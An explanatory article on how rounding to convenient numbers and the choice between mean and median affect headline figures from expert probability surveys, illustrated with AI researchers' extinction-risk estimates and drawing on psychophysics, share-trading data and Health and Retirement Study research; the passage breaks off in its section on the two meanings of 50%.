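# Round-number answers and the choice between mean and median in expert probability surveys

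## From a private judgement to a published number

People who need a probability for an event that has never happened can't count past cases, so they usually ask experts. In an expert probability survey, a research group puts one question to hundreds or thousands of specialists and publishes a single figure to represent all their answers. Two things besides the experts' views affect that figure. Most respondents give a round number, such as 5%, 10% or 50%, and the researchers have to choose a rule for combining the answers, usually the mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of people) or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted by size).

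The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) shows how much the choice between mean and median can matter. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, from December 2024. One question concerns the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. For 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. For 2024, the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled in a year while the mean rose by about an eighth, so a reader who saw only one of these figures could get a very different impression of how much AI researchers'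 worry had grown than a reader who saw only the other.

The mean can also change while the median stays the same. In a related question, AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the mean probability for the worst outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. Later sections explain how one figure can change without the other. The explanation starts with how a researcher's private opinion becomes a number in the press.

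### How experts come to be asked

Elicitation means asking people for probabilities or quantities by a set procedure. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the formal version, in which a facilitator who knows the procedure turns the judgements of one or more experts about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. The distribution gives a probability for each range of values the quantity might take. If there are several experts, they can either answer separately and have a formula combine the results (mathematical aggregation) or discuss the question and try to agree on a joint answer (behavioural aggregation). The European Food Safety Authority recommends three written protocols for such work. In one of them, developed by Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose true answers the facilitator already knows, and those who do better get more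 weight in the final figure.

Decision makers turn to these methods when the evidence is thin or mixed and they cannot delay the decision. How far they should trust the result depends on the task. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter written for conservation scientists, contrasts fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where experts get constant feedback and do well, with long-range risk assessment, where feedback comes late or never. In the second kind of field, credentials and years of experience are poor guides to whose judgement is best. Forecasts of the distant effects of AI are of this second kind, and Grace and her co-authors concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. ESPAI is also much less involved than a facilitated elicitation, since researchers receive an invitation by email and type numbers into a questionnaire,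 but it has many more participants.

### The basic terms

Suppose nine engineers estimate the chance that a dam will fail by 2050, and they answer 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 70%. These answers can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Asking people for probabilities or quantities by a set procedure | A facilitator puts the dam question to nine engineers and records nine percentages |
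| Rounding | Giving a round number instead of the number nearest to one's judgement | An engineer whose judgement is about 7% answers 5% |
| Heaping | The piling up of a group's answers on a few values | Six of the nine answers sit on just three values: 2%, 5% and 10% |
| Mean | The sum of the answers divided by the number of people | 135 / 9 = 15% |
| Median | The middle answer when all answers stand in order | The fifth of the nine answers, 5% |
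| Skew | A lopsided spread of answers, with a long tail on one side | Seven answers lie between 1% and 10%; the other two are 30% and 70% |
| Odds | For probability p, the ratio p/(1−p) | For 10%: 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, or 1 to 9 |
| Log odds | The natural logarithm of the odds | For 10%: ln 0.11 = −2.20 |

Some pooling rules average log odds instead of percentages, which makes them respond much more strongly to differences among small probabilities. On the percentage scale, the distance from 5% to 10% equals the distance from 50% to 55%, even though the first move doubles the probability and the second raises it by a tenth. In log odds, the first move covers 0.75 units and the second covers 0.20.

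The engineers' mean is 15%, three times their median of 5%. In any set of answers, the total amount by which some fall short of the mean equals the total amount by which others exceed it. Seven of the engineers fall short of 15%, by 70 percentage points in total, and two large answers exceed it by the same total. If the most worried engineer had said 90% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen to 17.2%. The median would still be 5%, because that engineer's answer was already in the upper half.

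Low probabilities easily produce this shape because the scale stops at zero. Someone who disagrees with the group's 5% can go at most five points lower but up to 95 points higher. When most people consider an event nearly certain, the tail runs the other way and the mean usually falls below the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers from the 2023 survey and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4% for the overall mean to be 16.2%.

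### Four steps, and what can go wrong at each

An expert's opinion becomes a published figure in four steps: the expert forms a judgement, the expert picks a number for it, someone pools the experts' numbers, and someone reports the result.

*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* argues that the procedure for asking experts partly shapes what they believe, so their answers are not simply numbers they already had in mind. O'Hagan demonstrated one such effect on people attending his courses. He asked them how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that the number exceeded 2 million. A random half got the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities to both questions than the people who started with 2 million. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards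 a number they have just seen. Only about 90 people answered each version, and they were not a random sample of any population, but nearly all of his ten courses showed the same pattern. A number mentioned early in a questionnaire could similarly shift experts' answers about AI.

Putting a number on a judgement is a separate step with its own problems. O'Hagan asked another class to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport and to give an upper limit for the journey time. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% confident of beating, others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. They moved their answers up or down only when asked the second question, to distinguish the two. O'Hagan notes that the sample was small, but the result suggests that "95%" meant little more to these people than "very likely". If that is how people use numbers,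 an expert who feels that a catastrophe is "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out" has no obvious reason to write 7% when 5% and 10% come to mind more easily. Readers cannot tell whether an answer of 5% stands for a considered 5%, a 3% or a 7%. When hundreds of people answer this way, their answers heap at round numbers.

The analyst has to choose how to pool the answers. Many formulas exist for turning a set of probabilities into one, and O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by Simon French that no fixed formula satisfies two reasonable requirements of consistency at once. He also asks whose opinion a pooled figure represents. In the dam example, the mean is 15%, but none of the nine engineers gave that answer. Surveys about dates involve still more choices. An ESPAI respondent who is asked when AI will reach some milestone gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains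 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three pairs and combine the curves, and both steps require decisions that the respondents had no part in.

Finally, someone chooses which figure to publish and how much to say about it. From the 2024 survey, Portfolio had the mean and median for the general question, as well as a mean of 18.2% for 1,489 answers to three wordings of the question combined. It also had the shares of those respondents who gave at least 10% (51% of them) and at least 25% (26%). All of these figures describe the results fairly, but they leave rather different impressions. Details also get lost when others report a result. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, presents a mean of 18%, a median of 10% and 1,489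 answers as the results of a single question. The error is harmless here because the mean for the general question is nearly the same as the mean for the three wordings combined, but it would matter if the two were further apart.

Losing the spread does more damage. Kauk put the 2023 extinction question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

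### Shifts and noise

AI Impacts' main defence against individual error is the number of people it asks. That works against some errors and is useless against others.

Take the target to be the average that a survey would find if every researcher in the field answered, and answered without rounding. (Whether that average is anywhere near the true risk is another matter, and nobody can check it.) A real survey can miss the target because of who happened to answer. One sample contains a few more pessimists, the next a few more optimists, and these accidents matter less as the sample grows. This is noise. A survey can also miss because something pushes the average in one direction whoever answers. This is bias, and it stays the same size at any sample size. If b is the bias, σ the standard deviation of the individual answers (their typical distance from the mean) and n the number of people,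 who answer independently of one another, then

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²/n.

Only the second term contains n. In Kauk's analysis, the standard deviation of the 2023 answers is 23.0 percentage points. With 25 respondents, the noise in the mean would be 23.0/√25, or 4.6 points. With the actual 1,321, it is about 0.6 points. If rounding pushes the average up by 2 points, nobody would notice in the small survey, because the noise is more than twice as large. In the large survey, the shift is still 2 points, which is about three times the noise, and the narrow margin of error printed beside the mean does not account for it. A narrow margin can also be mistaken for agreement among respondents. Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence interval around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people took part, not because the participants agreed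 more.

ESPAI's forecasts differ depending on how the question is asked, and a larger sample does not close the gap. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some received years and gave a probability for each; others received probabilities and gave the number of years until each. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Researchers who received years also gave later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and the 2023 survey had almost four times as many participants as the one before. At least one of the two ways of asking must be distorting the answer, perhaps both, and more respondents would only make each of the two conflicting dates more precise.

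Non-response can work the same way. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. According to Portfolio, the survey team believes researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these researchers see the risk differently from their academic colleagues, writing to another 20,000 authors from the same venues would not correct the resulting bias.

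Rounding errors can cancel out or bias the mean. When one person rounds 7% to 5% and another rounds 8% to 10%, their errors cancel in the mean, and in a large group most errors of this kind do. But if most people whose judgement is 1% or 2% write 5%, the mean will be too high however large the group is.

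## Why people answer in round numbers

An expert's survey answer can go wrong before it is pooled with others, either when she forms a judgement or when she picks a number to express it. Her judgement is imprecise and, when the probability is small, probably too high. She then tends to pick from a short list of convenient values. Psychologists have mostly studied these two stages separately, and their evidence comes largely from studies of dots, distances and share purchases, where there is a right answer or behaviour is easy to count.

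### The inner judgement

In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two weights is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, they will need a change from 1,000 grams to about 1,020 before they notice anything. Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so that every doubling feels like an equal step. This is the Weber–Fechner law. A century later the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers on their sensations and found that a power law described the answers better:

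R = a × Sⁿ

Here S is the physical size, R is the number people give for it, and a and n are constants fitted to the data. In experiments that Baird, Lewis and Romer (1970) analysed, n was 0.67 for judgements of area, so doubling an area raised the typical answer by only 59%. For distance, n was almost exactly 1. For the size of lines, triangles and gaps between dots, it was 1.25, so people exaggerated the differences.

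The two laws are compatible. Suppose the brain registers the logarithm of a size, with some noise, and the person hedges by moving the estimate towards a typical size M. If the measurement gets weight w,

ln R = w ln S + (1 − w) ln M.

Without logarithms, this is R = M¹⁻ʷ × Sʷ, which is Stevens's law with w as the exponent. *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience* uses a more elaborate model of this kind for estimates of distance. Hedging explains exponents below 1, but not the exponent of 1.25.

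Probabilities have a ceiling as well as a floor, so a plain logarithm doesn't suit them. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, compared how people distort probabilities and relative frequencies across decision-making, perception, memory-like judgements and movement tasks, and found very similar patterns. They proposed that the log odds of the stated probability are a linear function of the log odds of the true one:

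ln[π/(1−π)] = γ ln[p/(1−p)] + (1−γ) ln[p₀/(1−p₀)]

Here p is the true probability and π is the stated one. The slope γ sets how strongly people compress the scale, and p₀ is the one probability they get right on average. This equation has the same form as the equation for sizes, with log odds in place of logarithms and p₀ in place of the typical size.

Take a slope of 0.6 and a p₀ of 50%. The log odds of 50% are zero, so the second term drops out. A true probability of 1% has log odds of −4.60. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −2.76, which corresponds to odds of 0.063, or a stated probability of 6.0%. The same calculation for other values gives:

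| True probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 78.9% |
| 99% | 94.0% |

The overstatement is a factor of two for a true probability of 10% and a factor of sixteen for 0.1%. It also depends on p₀. If p₀ were 20% instead of 50%, a true 1% would be reported as 3.5%, and a true 50% as 36.5%. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, 22 people watched changing displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite, which corresponds to a slope above 1. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* applies the formula to probabilities that people state directly, when they rate how likely their own answer is to be correct on a scale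 such as 0 to 100.

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) derives log odds from Weber's law. Suppose a picture has 10 black dots and 90 white ones. If the brain registers each count on a logarithmic scale, the simplest way to compare them is to subtract one logarithm from the other, which gives ln 10 − ln 90 = −2.20, the log odds of 10%. The full version adds a small constant to each count because the logarithm of zero is infinite. On this scale, people distinguish proportions best near 0% and 100% and worst near 50%.

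Tong and colleagues then ask what the best guess would be for someone who knows that this inner signal is noisy. A signal that suggests 5% could have come from a true value a bit lower or a bit higher, and equal steps in log odds cover more percentage points on the higher side. Averaging over the possibilities therefore pulls the estimate upwards. When the noise is small and the person has no prior reason to favour any value, the average error is approximately

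2σ² p(1−p)(1−2p),

where σ is the size of the noise in log odds. With σ at 0.5, a true 5% comes out about 2.1 percentage points too high and a true 95% about 2.1 points too low. On this account the overstatement is the price of sensible guessing.

There are competing explanations for the distortion. One, which Tong and colleagues attribute to Fennell and Baddeley, assumes equal precision along the whole scale and says the distortion arises because errors near an edge can only go inwards. This predicts the largest distortion at 0% and 100%. Another is the bounded log-odds model from Zhang's laboratory, set out in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, in which the inner scale covers only a limited range. If someone's scale stopped at log odds of −4, for example, everything below 1.8% would feel the same. Tong and colleagues tested the models on data from 86 people who judged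 what percentage of the dots in a picture had a given colour. Models with equal precision everywhere failed to reproduce the pattern of errors, and the bounded model did not account for how much people's answers varied. Tong and colleagues' own model fitted better, but it is also more flexible because it can infer people's prior expectations from the data.

The experimenter knows the true probability, p, in all of these experiments, but nobody knows it for human extinction from AI. It is therefore impossible to estimate an AI researcher's slope on that question or to correct the published figures with the formula. The formula does give a reason to suspect that small stated probabilities are too high, though the size of the effect could be anywhere from negligible to several-fold.

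### Picking a number

Suppose the inner judgement has settled somewhere between 5% and 10%. The respondent still has to write something down.

In *Relative frequencies of numerical responses in ratio estimation*, Baird and his co-authors were among the first to count which numbers people choose. They tallied the answers from earlier experiments in which people had judged sizes. In the first series, 75 people gave 1,340 estimates of the areas of patterns, with the smallest pattern labelled 10. The participants could use any number, including fractions. Most used multiples of 10 and, less often, odd multiples of 5. The most common answer was 10, the number they had been given.

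A second series ruled out some mundane explanations. Thirty people in a dark room judged lines, triangles and pairs of dots against a standard labelled 100. Below 100 they again preferred multiples of 5 and 10, but above 100 they moved to multiples of 50 and 100. In the third series, eleven people made 1,760 judgements of area with no standard, choosing their own numbers. The pattern held, and for answers between 1 and 10 they mostly used whole numbers, with some halves. So the gaps between favoured numbers widen as the numbers get larger. This roughly fits Weber's law, which implies that people's precision falls as magnitude rises, but the counts don't show that one causes the other. In the distance judgements, the favoured numbers seemed to have little to do with the actual distances shown.

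Baird and colleagues also calculated how rounding to equal steps changes the mean when the underlying judgements follow a bell curve. If nearly everyone's judgement is 7% and everyone rounds to the nearest 5, the mean is 5%, two points too low. The error in the mean is at most half a step. Once the standard deviation of the judgements exceeds half a step, some people round up and others down, and the bias almost disappears. They called the statistical effects "not dramatic". Their calculation assumes symmetrical judgements and evenly spaced round numbers, but answers about unlikely events meet neither condition.

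The German economist Wulf Albers proposed that people start with 1, 2 and 5, multiplied by any power of ten, and build every other number by adding and subtracting these "full step numbers", using each at most once. For example, 42 is 50 − 10 + 2. Albers and Guentzel (1998) checked this on probabilities in *The Boundedly Rational Decision Process Creating Probability Responses*. Guentzel interviewed 30 people, who answered questions and then described how they had reached their numbers. In the resulting model, people start from 0, 50 or 100 and add or subtract one full step number, trying others until no single step gets them closer. They then refine the result with smaller and smaller steps, and stop when they can't judge any more finely.

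For a judgement of about 7%, someone might start at 0, try 10, find it too high, try 5, and then add 2. Someone with a vaguer judgement would stop at 5. The theory therefore treats a round answer as evidence about how finely a person could judge. (The starting point of 50 has a complication of its own, since some people write 50% to mean "don't know".)

The model describes 127 of the 134 reports that Albers and Guentzel considered. That is less impressive because they left out every report in which the person remembered only the final number, which would exclude people who went straight to 10% without any steps. People's descriptions of their own thinking are also unreliable, particularly when the thinking took a few seconds. I would put more weight on what people do when nobody asks them to explain themselves, and share trading provides a very large record of that.

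Converse and Dennis (2018), in *The role of "Prominent Numbers" in open numerical judgment*, examined 3 billion stock trades. They define prominent numbers as the powers of ten with their doubles and halves (5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and so on), the same list as Albers's. Trade sizes clustered on these numbers. According to the McIntire School of Commerce's *Pick a Number, Not Just Any Number*, trades of 500 or 1,000 shares were significantly more common than trades of 400 or 600, which are just as round in the ordinary sense. A habit of trading in hundreds wouldn't explain why people prefer 500 to 400, though it would explain why they avoid 487. Guo (2020) describes a similar pattern after stock splits. Some buyers would have needed 667 shares to keep their spending the same, but almost none bought that number, and most commonly they bought 500 or 1,000.

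People rely more on round numbers when they have less time or attention to give to an answer. Converse and Dennis found more clustering in trades made in the hour after US Federal Reserve statements, when traders have to move quickly, than in trades made 24 hours later. Traders did not control the timing, but a Federal Reserve statement changes more than the pace of trading, so experiments were a useful check. In these, people relied more on prominent numbers when they were told to hurry or had to keep something else in mind. A correlational study also found stronger clustering where people had a wider range of plausible values. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports a related result for the inner judgement. People's estimates of number became less precise as the range of possible numbers widened, though the imprecision grew less than proportionally to the range.

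These results complicate Albers's reading of a round answer. If the same person gives rounder numbers when hurried, some round answers come from people who could have been more precise with more effort. AI researchers working through a long questionnaire may well be among them, and the range of plausible answers about extinction is about as wide as a percentage scale allows. People also take precise numbers as a sign of confidence, so an unsure expert may write 10% rather than 8.5% to avoid misleading readers about how confident they are.

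The prominent numbers suit small probabilities better than their uneven spacing suggests. The gaps between 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% grow from 1 to 10 percentage points, but in log odds they are 0.70, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.81. Someone who judges probability on a scale close to log odds would therefore lose a similar amount of detail by rounding at each step.

### When a coarse answer costs little

The less a person knew to begin with, the less information a round answer loses. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suggest in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people may know very little. In their model, people judge how likely something is by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting how often it happens, since the brain doesn't store probabilities.

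Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock coconuts off their stands. A player who imagines a single throw, and sees it succeed, could conclude that success is certain. That would be a foolish estimate, so the model has people temper the count with a prior expectation:

estimate = (k + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of imagined cases, k is the number in which the event happens, and β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, imagining a single case in which the event happens gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. Zhu and colleagues estimate a much weaker prior, with β at about 0.27, from how English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance".

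Zhu and colleagues built the model to explain why people's probabilities contradict one another and avoid the extremes, but it also implies that rounding can add little error when people imagine only a few cases. Suppose someone imagines ten cases, with β at 0.27. The estimate is 2.6% if the event occurs in none of them, 12.0% if it occurs in one and 21.5% if it occurs in two, with no possible values in between. If the person's underlying belief corresponds to 10%, the estimate will typically vary by about 9 percentage points from one attempt to the next. Rounding to the nearest 5 can move it by at most 2.5 points. Even if rounding moved every answer by the full 2.5 points, independently of the sampling error, the typical error would rise only from 9.0 to about 9.3 points.

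Ten imagined cases are even less informative at lower probabilities. An event with a 2% chance fails to occur in any of the ten 82% of the time, and one with a 5% chance fails to occur 60% of the time, so two people with these different beliefs would often reach the same estimate. A reliably precise estimate would require far more cases than anyone could imagine. Zhu and colleagues cite Jacob Bernoulli's calculation that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be almost sure of coming within 2 percentage points of the true probability.

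The prior also raises estimates of small probabilities. For a belief of 1% and ten cases, the average estimate is (0.1 + 0.27)/10.54, or 3.5%. With these settings, the sampler's average estimate can't fall below 2.6%. Zhang and Maloney's formula has a similar effect, but its stated probability shrinks towards zero as the true one does.

It is less clear that the model describes how experts think about AI. Nobody can recall a past case of extinction by AI, so experts would have to imagine every case, and the cases that come to mind most easily may not be the most likely. In a classic experiment that Zhu and colleagues mention, people estimated that a few pages of a novel contained more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, although every word in the first group also belongs to the second. An expert might also reason from an argument or repeat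 a colleague's figure instead of imagining cases. Nobody knows how many cases people typically draw, either. The argument that rounding loses little holds for someone who draws ten cases but is weaker for someone who draws a thousand.

It also concerns a single person's answer. In a large survey the sampling errors mostly average out, but a shared rounding habit does not.

### Typing a number or marking a scale

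If round answers come partly from the need to produce a numeral, people who don't have to produce one should give fewer round answers. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, tested this in two online experiments with 1,805 people in Japan.

In the first experiment, participants saw nine pictures of dots for five seconds each and estimated the number of dots, from 0 to 1,000. In the second, they answered eleven general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mont Blanc, within a given range. Each experiment had seven groups of about 130 people. One group typed a number into a box. The other six marked a position on a line, either by dragging a marker from zero or by clicking on an empty line, depending on the group. The line had labels only at its ends, at its ends and midpoint, or at every quarter, again depending on the group. Honda and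 colleagues counted multiples of 100 as round in the dots task and adapted this definition to the range of each general-knowledge question.

| Result | Dots (9 questions) | General knowledge (11 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of round answers, typing | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Average number of round answers, six scales | 0.6 to 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Questions on which the group's error was indistinguishable from zero, typing | 4 | 3 |
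| The same, six scales | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 |

People who typed their answers gave round numbers on somewhat more than half of the questions. Those who used a scale rarely did, and the design of the scale made no significant difference. Few answers fell on the scales' labels. Typed answers were concentrated on fewer distinct values but were no less accurate overall. They also varied more, with the largest standard deviation on eight of the nine dots questions and ten of the eleven others.

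To see how rounding affects a group, Honda and colleagues drew random groups of 2, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 people from each format, took the mean of their answers and measured its distance from the truth. They did this 5,000 times for each question and group size. They then fitted a curve to the share of the worst error that averaging removed:

share removed = a × (1 − 1/(1 + bn))

Here n is the group size, a is the largest possible benefit from averaging, and b is how quickly the benefit grows as people are added. For example, a pair of people gets half of the possible benefit when b is 0.5 and a sixth when b is 0.1. The typing group had the lowest b on all nine dots questions and on eight of the eleven general-knowledge questions, so small groups of typists gained less from averaging.

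Large groups of typists did not generally do worse. Their a was the highest of all seven formats on some questions and the lowest on others, depending on whether the popular round numbers were near the truth. On the first dots question, pairs of typists did about as badly as the worst scale group, but groups of more than 20 typists beat the best scale group.

Honda and colleagues attribute the slower improvement to rounding. The typed answers had a larger standard deviation, which could also explain it, because more widely spread answers need a bigger group before their errors average out. Typing a number and marking a line may differ in ways other than rounding. Rounding the scale answers to the nearest 100 and rerunning the simulation would help separate the two explanations.

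The participants were members of a commercial survey panel who received about 70 yen each, and they had little confidence in their answers. Honda and colleagues acknowledge that some may have put in little effort or looked things up. None answered as an expert or gave a probability. The experiments make it likely that the answer box produces part of the heaping in AI surveys, and Honda and colleagues recommend scales as an easy remedy. The disadvantage they found for groups of two or ten matters more for small expert panels than for a survey of 1,500 researchers. The experiments with dots and mountains also can't show which way rounding shifts the mean when most respondents consider an event unlikely and the nearest convenient answers are 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

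## How probability answers are rounded, and what is lost

A question that asks for a whole percentage allows 101 answers, but most people use only the 21 that are multiples of 5. The largest body of evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a survey of older Americans that has run every two years since 1992. Each round includes dozens of questions about the chance of future events, such as the respondent's own death or a fall in the stock market.

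### How often people round

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined the seven rounds from 2002 to 2014. In the 2014 round, 17,647 people were asked up to 31 such questions. Only 18% gave any answer that was not a multiple of 5. Another 43% gave at least one odd multiple of 5, such as 15 or 85, but nothing finer, and 33% gave only multiples of 10. A further 5% or so used only 0, 50 and 100.

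The pattern varies with the subject of the question. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each kind of answer to four of the questions. The small remainder in each row gave no answer.

| Chance that… | Times asked | 50 | 0 or 100 | Other multiples of 10 | 25 or 75 | Other multiples of 5 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will live to 75 or more | 56,497 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 39.0 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
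| The US will have a depression within ten years | 50,661 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 39.8 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| The stock market will be higher in a year | 8,615 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 38.7 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| My medical costs will exceed $8,000 next year | 36,369 | 7.9 | 26.0 | 41.9 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 7.1 |

The medical question drew more unrounded answers than any other in the study, and nearly all of them were close to 0 or 100. Giustinelli and colleagues found that people generally round less near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Because most answers to the medical question were low, a fair comparison uses the share of unrounded answers within each part of the scale. Among answers below 25 or above 75, excluding 0 and 100, 37% were not multiples of 10. Among answers from 25 to 75, excluding 25, 50 and 75, only 5% were not. For the question about living to 75, the corresponding figures are 17% and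 8%.

Individual respondents show the same difference. Depending on the topic of the questions, between 40% and 61% of about 28,000 respondents rounded more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only 3% to 7% did the reverse. The method may exaggerate the gap a little, because it uses answers from anywhere on the scale to classify how someone rounds near the ends, but only answers from the middle to classify how they round there. Even so, a low answer probably represents a narrower range than one near the middle. A respondent who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance has probably distinguished that from 0% and 10%, whereas an answer of 40% could easily mean anything from 35% to 45%.

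People who round coarsely in one survey wave tend to do so in the next, though less consistently than the raw percentages suggest. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories by the finest answer they gave. Between 2002 and 2014, 39% of 8,348 people stayed in the same category, and 78% either stayed or moved to a neighbouring one, which they consider remarkably stable. But because two of the seven categories contain more than 70% of the respondents, assigning people at random, in the proportions found in those two waves, would have left about 29% in the same category and about 69% in the same or a neighbouring one. A single wave also measures the habit poorly, because one unusually fine answer is enough to move a person into another category.

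### From a point to an interval

A researcher who takes "5%" at face value assumes that the respondent meant 5%, not 4% or 6%. Researchers can instead treat the answer as a range. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020), a paper on testing whether people's expectations match what later happens to them, gives the basic rule that if people round to the nearest 5, an answer of 5% means only that the belief lies between 2.5% and 7.5%.

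How wide the range should be depends on the person's rounding rule, which nobody observes. The same answer can cover very different beliefs:

| Rounding rule | "0%" | "5%" | "10%" | "50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0–0.5 | 4.5–5.5 | 9.5–10.5 | 49.5–50.5 |
| Nearest 5 | 0–2.5 | 2.5–7.5 | 7.5–12.5 | 47.5–52.5 |
| Nearest 10 | 0–5 | not used | 5–15 | 45–55 |
| Nearest 25 | 0–12.5 | not used | not used | 37.5–62.5 |
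| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 0–25 | not used | not used | 25–75 |
| Nearest of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and their mirror images (80, 90 and so on) | 0–0.5 | 3.5–7.5 | 7.5–15 | 35–65 |

The last rule uses the prominent numbers that people favour in share trading and other settings. Its ranges are lopsided, so someone who answers 10% could believe the probability is anywhere from 7.5% to 15%.

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed inferring how a person rounds an answer from the rest of their answers. Someone who answers 20, 50, 70 and 100 shows no sign of using steps smaller than 10, so the analyst treats each answer as rounded to the nearest 10. Someone who also answers 35 sometimes uses steps of 5, so the analyst assumes a narrower range around each of her answers. Manski and Molinari had only the 2006 round of the HRS. They and Giustinelli later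 used seven rounds, with an average of 107 answers per person, to infer separate rounding habits for different subjects and for the ends and the middle of the scale.

Their own example is a person who answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The analyst first separates the two answers near the ends, 5 and 85, from the two in the middle, 30 and 60. Both of the outer answers are odd multiples of 5, so this person rounds to the nearest 5 near the ends, or more finely. Both middle answers are multiples of 10, so the rule there is the nearest 10. The analyst then draws a range of the matching width around each answer:

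- 5 becomes 2.5 to 7.5, and 85 becomes 82.5 to 87.5.
- 30 becomes 25 to 35, and 60 becomes 55 to 65.

The 2010 method used one rounding rule for the whole scale, so it would have treated all four answers as rounded to the nearest 5. It would have read 30 as 27.5 to 32.5, which is too narrow if this person rounds to the nearest 10 in the middle of the scale. The later method also requires two finely rounded answers, instead of one, to put someone in a finer category.

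It is safer to assume too wide a range around a rounded answer than too narrow a one. A range that is too wide still contains the person's belief and only makes the analysis less precise, whereas one that is too narrow may exclude the belief, which would make the analysis wrong. The widest range, 0 to 100, is always correct but tells us nothing, and any narrower range rests on an assumption about how people round. Wider ranges also make claims harder to refute. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* points out that when the data are ranges, more patterns of belief count as consistent with the theory under test.

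Giustinelli and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong without ranges. Suppose two people round to the nearest 25, and one puts her chance of living past 75 at 40% while the other puts it at 60%. Both answer 50%. If the second person works much longer hours because she expects to live longer, an analyst will look for another cause, since their expectations appear identical. Now suppose their beliefs are 37% and 38%. The first person answers 25% and the second 50%, so a one-point difference looks like a 25-point difference.

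The method needs many answers from each person, which is a serious obstacle for surveys of AI researchers. A handful of probabilities gives the analyst little evidence of a respondent's rounding habit, so the analyst has to assume one. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that personal characteristics might help. In the HRS, people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less, but the differences were modest. One pattern was to answer health questions in multiples of 5 near 0% and 100% and multiples of 10 in between. For a white woman in her fifties with a bachelor's degree, the predicted chance of this pattern rises from 18% to 22% when her cognitive score moves from one standard deviation below average to one above. AI researchers are highly educated and probably round more finely than the average American pensioner, but this is a guess about a different population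 answering different questions.

Assigning a range to each answer also assumes that the respondent has an exact belief and rounds it. Some respondents may have only a vague belief, such as "somewhere between 2% and 10%". Giustinelli and colleagues note that their method still works if the range they assign contains the respondent's whole range, but they would rather let such people state a range directly.

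### The two meanings of 50%

In many surveys, the most common single answer is 50%, which is also the hardest to interpret. Someone who gives it may believe that the event is as likely to happen as not, or may mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea.

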